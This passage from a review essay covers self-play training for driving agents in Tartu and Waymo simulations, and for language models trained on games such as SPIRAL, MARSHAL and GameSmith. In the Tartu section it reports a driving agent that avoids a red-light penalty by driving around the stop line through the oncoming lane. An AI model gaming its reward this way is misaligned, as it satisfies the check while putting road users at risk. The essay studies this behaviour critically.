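They also report that the agent drove on the left in places where people do, without explicit instruction. The map already contains much of this convention, because it marks each lane's direction and the simulator penalises driving against it.

### Why the Tartu agents fell short

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, applied Gigaflow's approach to developing a self-driving car for Tartu, Estonia. They trained in PufferDrive on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each training game put 32 vehicles in an area 200 metres square, with parked cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

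Two networks each trained for eight to ten days on a single B200 GPU. One was a Transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The other, called Deep Sets, used simpler pooling and an LSTM. Each had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's network.

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
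| CARLA driving score, three sets of routes | 30, 27, 18 | 29, 17, 23 | 93, 99, 92 |
| CARLA route completed | 56%, 52%, 36% | 84%, 80%, 67% | 97%, 99%, 99% |
| Collisions in Waymax | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

In CARLA, the Transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's agent did. Its low driving scores came largely from traffic violations. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 cases in which it ran a red light. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but their own simulator didn't. In the rest, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the lane entering the junction.

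Gigaflow's agent rarely ran red lights, although its simulator seems to have treated them in much the same way. Sisask and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Gigaflow's larger network, longer training and use of CARLA's maps are all possible reasons.

Their agents had no reward for obeying stop signs, which the Tartu map doesn't distinguish from give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 recorded violations, there was nobody to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% the violation created a dangerous situation.

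Another test used 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one case. The agents had learned to avoid each other without using the right-of-way rule that people rely on.

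This is a more dangerous form of the convention problem seen in Overcooked and Hanabi. Both drivers are copies of one network, so each can roughly predict what the other will do and gains nothing from a rule about priority. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and a car trained through self-play may not.

The agents also treated pedestrians inconsistently. They stopped for 39% of people waiting at a crossing. When a person was already walking across, the agents stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71% and drove in front in 15%. By contrast, they learned to turn from the correct lane, failing in only one of 128 tests. The map's lanes and waypoints make that rule useful to a driver even when nobody else is around.

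The settings for individual drivers worked as intended, but each driver's safety also depended heavily on others. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a collision penalty below a tenth of the maximum, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a driver by chance. The other driver's caution made little difference.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Sisask and colleagues suggest adding either more explicit rewards or human data. Needing a lot of human data would be a drawback, because agents would then depend on recordings that seldom include dangerous situations. *SPACeR* (2025) guided self-play with a large model of human driving that had learned from Waymo's full training set. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human data this kind of training needs.

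They first trained a network to imitate a small sample of human driving, then froze it. A second network learned by self-play, with the same simple rewards for arriving, colliding and leaving the road. An extra term penalised it for differing from the first. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{PPO}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\right]$$

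Here τ is the imitation network, π is the network in training, o is an observation and a is an action. L_PPO is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose τ brakes with probability 0.9 in some situation and otherwise keeps going. If π also brakes with probability 0.9, the sum is 0. The sum rises to 0.37 if π brakes with probability 0.5, and to 1.76 if it brakes with probability 0.1. The agent can still depart from human habits where the reward for doing so is large enough.

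Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU and covered about 63 years of simulated driving. The researchers then tested the agents in 10,000 new Waymo scenes where all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counts as "at fault" if the agent caused it.

| Training | Human data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
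| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning in simulation | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The agents also drove more like people, waiting for others to pass where the agent trained only by self-play would squeeze through a narrow gap. But they left the road more than twice as often. The combined rate of all collisions and road departures was 3.3% without human data and 3.4% with it, so the data improved how the agents treated other road users but did not reduce the total number of incidents.

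The recorded road users also couldn't react to the agent. This makes the test strict in one way, since nobody brakes to avoid a careless agent. But the test doesn't measure whether a person would understand what the agent was about to do, or how the agent would respond to someone who hesitated or waved it through.

### From exact positions to cameras

All the agents so far received exact positions and speeds, sometimes with added noise. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors. Sisask and colleagues list hidden objects and detection errors among the main obstacles to using their agents in Tartu.

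Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained agents to drive from images. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws vehicles and pedestrians as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. This is fast enough for 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU. Learning from such images by reinforcement learning alone would still have cost too much, because a large vision network has to run at every step. The researchers therefore split the training into three stages:

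1. A small "teacher" network learned by self-play from exact positions, with varied rewards like Gigaflow's.
2. A larger "student" network drove every car using only the images. At each situation the student reached, the teacher showed where it would have driven from there, and the student learned to match it.
3. The researchers retrained only the part of the student that interprets images, using matching pairs of real and simulated views.

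As in Tencent's second training stage for Honor of Kings, the student does the driving and so learns to recover from its own mistakes.

Rowe and colleagues tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator with realistic images. The student scored 38.5 out of 100 for driving, compared with 35.7 for the same type of network trained on human driving. In the most difficult scenes, it scored 21.6 against the other network's 32.5. The results show that self-play can compete with imitation from images, but both networks completed only about half of their routes on average, far below what driving on a real road would require.

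Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a 2023 drone-racing study by Kaufmann and colleagues, in which a drone trained in simulation won real races against each of three human champions. The researchers had used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. But the drone had learned to fly the course alone, as fast as possible, and took no account of its opponent in a race. The study therefore shows that a policy can move from simulation to a real aircraft, but not how well skills learned against other racers would transfer.

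### What carried over from team games

PPO, shared parameters and fast simulation worked in simulated traffic much as they had in Dota 2 and hide-and-seek. But the amount of experience alone didn't determine the result. In the Tartu experiments, the Deep Sets network trained on 11 times as much experience as the Transformer but collided about twice as often in Waymax.

Sisask and colleagues helped their agents transfer to new simulators by randomly varying the strength of each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. The network did not receive these changes as input. Agents trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls.

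A simple reward was enough to teach agents to reach a destination and avoid most crashes. Researchers disagree about how simple the reward can be if agents are to drive like humans. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call theirs minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned terms in it and consider this laborious engineering. The Tartu results support the second view, because small gaps in the penalties led to large differences in how the agents behaved at stop lines.

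Human conventions are harder to learn through self-play because the agents can drive safely among themselves without following those conventions. In the driving tests described here, the other drivers were copies of the agent, recordings or scripted cars. A study like those in Overcooked, with people driving alongside the agents in a simulator, would show much more directly whether people and agents can share a road.

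## Language models trained by playing games against themselves

Nearly all the agents described so far started with random parameters, and most trained to be good at the game itself. Since at least 2024, researchers have also taken language models already trained on large amounts of text, had them play simple games against themselves, and tested whether they got better at mathematics, science questions or working with other models. This is ambitious, because hide-and-seek training gave only small and uneven benefits even on new tasks with the same boxes and ramps.

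The language model receives a written description of the position and writes a response containing its reasoning and then a move. The whole response counts as one action. Training updates the model's parameters, unlike in *AgentGarten*, where the agents only added lessons to a playbook. Training also takes far fewer games than it did in 2019, when the hide-and-seek agents played nearly 500 million. SPIRAL, the first system described here, made 400 updates with 128 samples each, so it learned from at most about 51,000 games.

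### SPIRAL

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe; Kuhn Poker, which has only three cards but still allows bluffing; and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade resources that they value differently. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, while a draw gives both 0. The same model plays both sides, and its prompt includes which player it is.

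The two sides often have unequal chances. If the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest, its average result is 0.2. Training on the raw results would then tend to reinforce whatever the first player wrote and discourage whatever the second wrote, regardless of quality. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average, b, for each game G and role p, and uses it to calculate the advantage:

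$$b_{G,p}\leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p,\qquad A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

R is the result and α is 0.95. If the first player's average is 0.2, a win raises it to 0.24 and gives an advantage of 0.76. A loss lowers it to 0.14 and gives an advantage of −1.14. If the player wins 60% of games, these advantages average zero.

Without the separate averages, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%.

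The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involve games. "Base" models have had no training to follow instructions.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating expert games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
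| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that had already been trained further gained 2.0 and 1.4. The expert games were 25,000 wins by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself. Doubling the number of expert games didn't raise the 4B model's score.

Liu and colleagues also trained the 4B model on Kuhn Poker against fixed opponents. It averaged 29.6 after playing Mistral-Small-3 and 33.4 after playing Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, both below its starting score of 34.0. Self-play on the same game raised its average to 43.4. The researchers think the model learned to exploit its fixed opponents instead of learning to reason. But the model lost every game at the start of the Gemini run, which gave it little to learn from. A fixed opponent of similar strength would have been a fairer comparison.

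The model's average win rate against an outside model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, rose from 18% to 47% in the three training games. This is better evidence of progress than its results against its own earlier versions. The paper reports that the model always won just over half its games against a version from 16 updates earlier, and presents this as evidence that self-play kept providing a challenge, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half.

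### MARSHAL

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a cooperative game, Mini Hanabi. They trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length, on this game, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker. They then tested it on a harder game related to each: Simple Hanabi, Connect Four and Leduc Hold'em.

MARSHAL builds on GRPO, a method related to PPO that has no value function and instead compares each result with others from the same group. Applied directly to a game, GRPO gives every turn the same advantage. MARSHAL gives turn *k* credit only for rewards from that turn onwards:

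$$A_k^{p}=\sum_{j\geq k} r_j^{p}-\mathrm{mean}(R^{p})$$

Here *r* is the reward at each turn, and the mean covers all such sums for players in role *p*. Suppose a Hanabi team plays only one card correctly, on a player's second turn, and the mean is 0.4. That player's first two turns get an advantage of 0.6, and the later turns get −0.4.

Taking the mean separately for each role matters most when the roles have different prospects. Without separate means, the Leduc Hold'em score of the model trained on Kuhn Poker fell from 64 to 36 when it moved first and from 62 to 22 when it moved second, on a scale from 0 for the worst observed play to 100 for the best possible. Separate means made less difference to the model trained on Hanabi, where both players share the reward.

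The skills carried over to the unseen games. Yuan and colleagues report improvements of up to 28.7% for the 4B model. An 8B model improved from 7 to 54 at Leduc Hold'em, from 5 to 37 at Simple Hanabi and from 10 to 22 at Connect Four.

Training against fixed opponents again transferred worse to other games. A model trained on Kuhn Poker against a player using the game's equilibrium strategy scored exactly 0 in all five other games. Even a weak strategy would probably have won occasionally, so the model may no longer have been able to produce valid moves.

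### What the cooperative game added

Yuan and colleagues also placed the trained models in two systems that answer questions through discussion: MAD, where models argue opposing sides, and AutoGen, where they work together on an answer. The table gives average scores on seven tests, mostly of mathematics.

| Games in training | Model alone | MAD | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
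| Tic-tac-toe | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker | – | 75.24 | 80.34 |
| All three | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of adding Hanabi, which raised the AutoGen score by 1.81 points and the MAD score by 0.72. Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperative games are necessary for good results in cooperative systems.

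The evidence for this is weak. Two of the seven tests are maths competitions with only 30 and 40 questions, and three extra correct answers on them account for over 70% of the AutoGen difference. Training on Kuhn Poker alone, which involves no cooperation, also gave the same AutoGen score as training on Hanabi alone.

Including Hanabi in training had a much clearer effect on game scores, raising them from 24 to 54 in Mini Hanabi and from 11 to 37 in Simple Hanabi. But the model's partner was a copy of itself, and agents can score extremely well with copies while doing very badly with unfamiliar partners. Each MAD or AutoGen system presumably used copies of one model too, so these tests don't show whether training makes a model better at working with a different one.

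Yuan and colleagues also classified the MAD system's errors on a set of hard science questions. Coordination failures, such as ignoring another member's input, fell by 11.5%, more than formatting errors and similar problems did. They also give an example from AutoGen in which the model treated its partner's failure to end the conversation as a sign that the partner might be unsure. This is sensible, but a single example can't show that training on Hanabi produced the behavior.

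### What the training cost

Training the 4B model with SPIRAL took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours. Yuan and colleagues also used eight H100s. OpenAI's Rerun used about 6,700 times as many GPU-hours as SPIRAL, though on older chips.

This comparison leaves out the pretraining that SPIRAL depends on. At the usual six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), pretraining a model with 4 billion parameters takes 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 280 petaflop/s-days, per trillion tokens. Pretraining on fewer than three trillion tokens would therefore take as much computing as all of OpenAI Five's updates, and models like this are often trained on far more. Even with the chips at top speed, SPIRAL's 200 GPU-hours come to only about 8 petaflop/s-days.

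### Could other training have done the same?

Liu and colleagues trained the same 4B base model with ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems, and it averaged 46.0, slightly better than the 44.5 it reached with SPIRAL's self-play. Maths training followed by SPIRAL reached 47.9, so the games may add something, although longer training could also explain the difference. The practical advantage of games is that nobody has to collect problems with known answers.

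An opponent doesn't seem to be necessary either. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7B model that trained only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of very hard maths problems it could solve at least once in 32 tries rose from 16% to 36%.

Some models improve even when the reward carries no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the maths test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. The model may already have seen the test, since it could reconstruct the rest of over half the problems when given the first 60% of each. Another possible explanation, suggested by *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is that training can make existing abilities easier to use.

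These results are a reason for caution about SPIRAL, but not for dismissing it. SPIRAL used the newer Qwen3, and Octothinker also gained 8 points. Training against fixed opponents failed, so not every kind of game training helps. A more direct test would keep the self-play games but assign the wins at random.

Part of SPIRAL's gain may come from learning to give answers in the required form. Before training, the 4B model's games lasted 1.69 moves on average, although a win at tic-tac-toe takes at least five. The model also did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker, so it was probably making many invalid moves. It won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, which was not used in training. Every trained version won at least 97.6%, including one trained only on tic-tac-toe. So did Qwen's instruction-trained model, which had no SPIRAL training.

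Learning the answer format could also raise scores on maths tests. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports a gain of 19.8 points on MATH-500 from rewarding a model only for including the marker meant to surround its final answer. SPIRAL's models put their moves inside the same marker. Liu and colleagues gave the base models worked examples in the tests, which should have reduced the effect of format on the comparison.

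Starting scores can also be misleadingly low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5 probably scores below its actual ability before training because the prompts are unsuitable. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* finds that starting scores were far too low in most of the seven popular reinforcement learning papers it examines.

### Later attempts

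In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code. On the same eight tests, the 4B model's average rose by about 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Half of that gain came from one test, and the score on another fell. However, they were proposing a rival method, and the model may not have trained for long enough, since their runs used only about 30 GPU-hours on older chips. Their starting score on MATH-500 was 65.8, while Liu and colleagues had measured 73.4 for the same model, a difference larger than SPIRAL's reported gain on that test.

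Their own method uses GPT-4 to judge the reasoning in each game and gives more weight to games with general reasoning, such as working through every case. The gain of about 10 points suggests that winning alone is a poor guide to which reasoning is useful elsewhere, but the method also depends on a stronger model's judgement.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, separated the effects of imitation from those of self-play. They first trained models to imitate Qwen3-32B as it either solved ordinary reasoning problems or played SPIRAL's three games, using the same amount of text in each case. They then trained the models that had imitated games by self-play. Scores are averages over 13 tests.

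| Starting model | Before | After imitation on problems | After imitation on games | After games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

For three of the four models, games were about as good a source of examples as ordinary problems, but Mistral did much better with the problems. Self-play then added only 0.2 to 1.9 points, though it might have added more if it had started from the original models, as in SPIRAL.

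Li and colleagues also tested whether the format alone could explain the result. They trained the 4B model to imitate moves in the right format but with the reasoning removed, and its score fell to 28.8. The format alone was therefore not enough, though this training also taught the model to answer without reasoning, which may itself have lowered the score.

They then had a language model invent 26 more games, which they checked by having a different model program each one independently from the same description. With so many games and variants, each comes up only a few times, so a separate running average for each is unreliable. Their method combines the average result of the other plays in the current batch, ȳ, with a prediction *m* based on the game's rules, its size and the player's role:

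$$b=\frac{K\bar{y}+\kappa m}{K+\kappa}$$

K is the number of other plays, and κ, set to 4, controls the prediction's weight. With four other plays averaging 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1, b is 0.3. Self-play with this method added 0.3 to 2.8 points after imitation on the larger set of games.

Training on more kinds of game also helped at the imitation stage. With the number of example games fixed, the 4B model's average rose from 59.1 with four kinds of game to 63.5 with 23. Li and colleagues didn't compare self-play with further training on maths problems or solo puzzles, starting from the same imitation-trained model. That comparison would show more directly whether self-play adds anything that other reinforcement learning doesn't.
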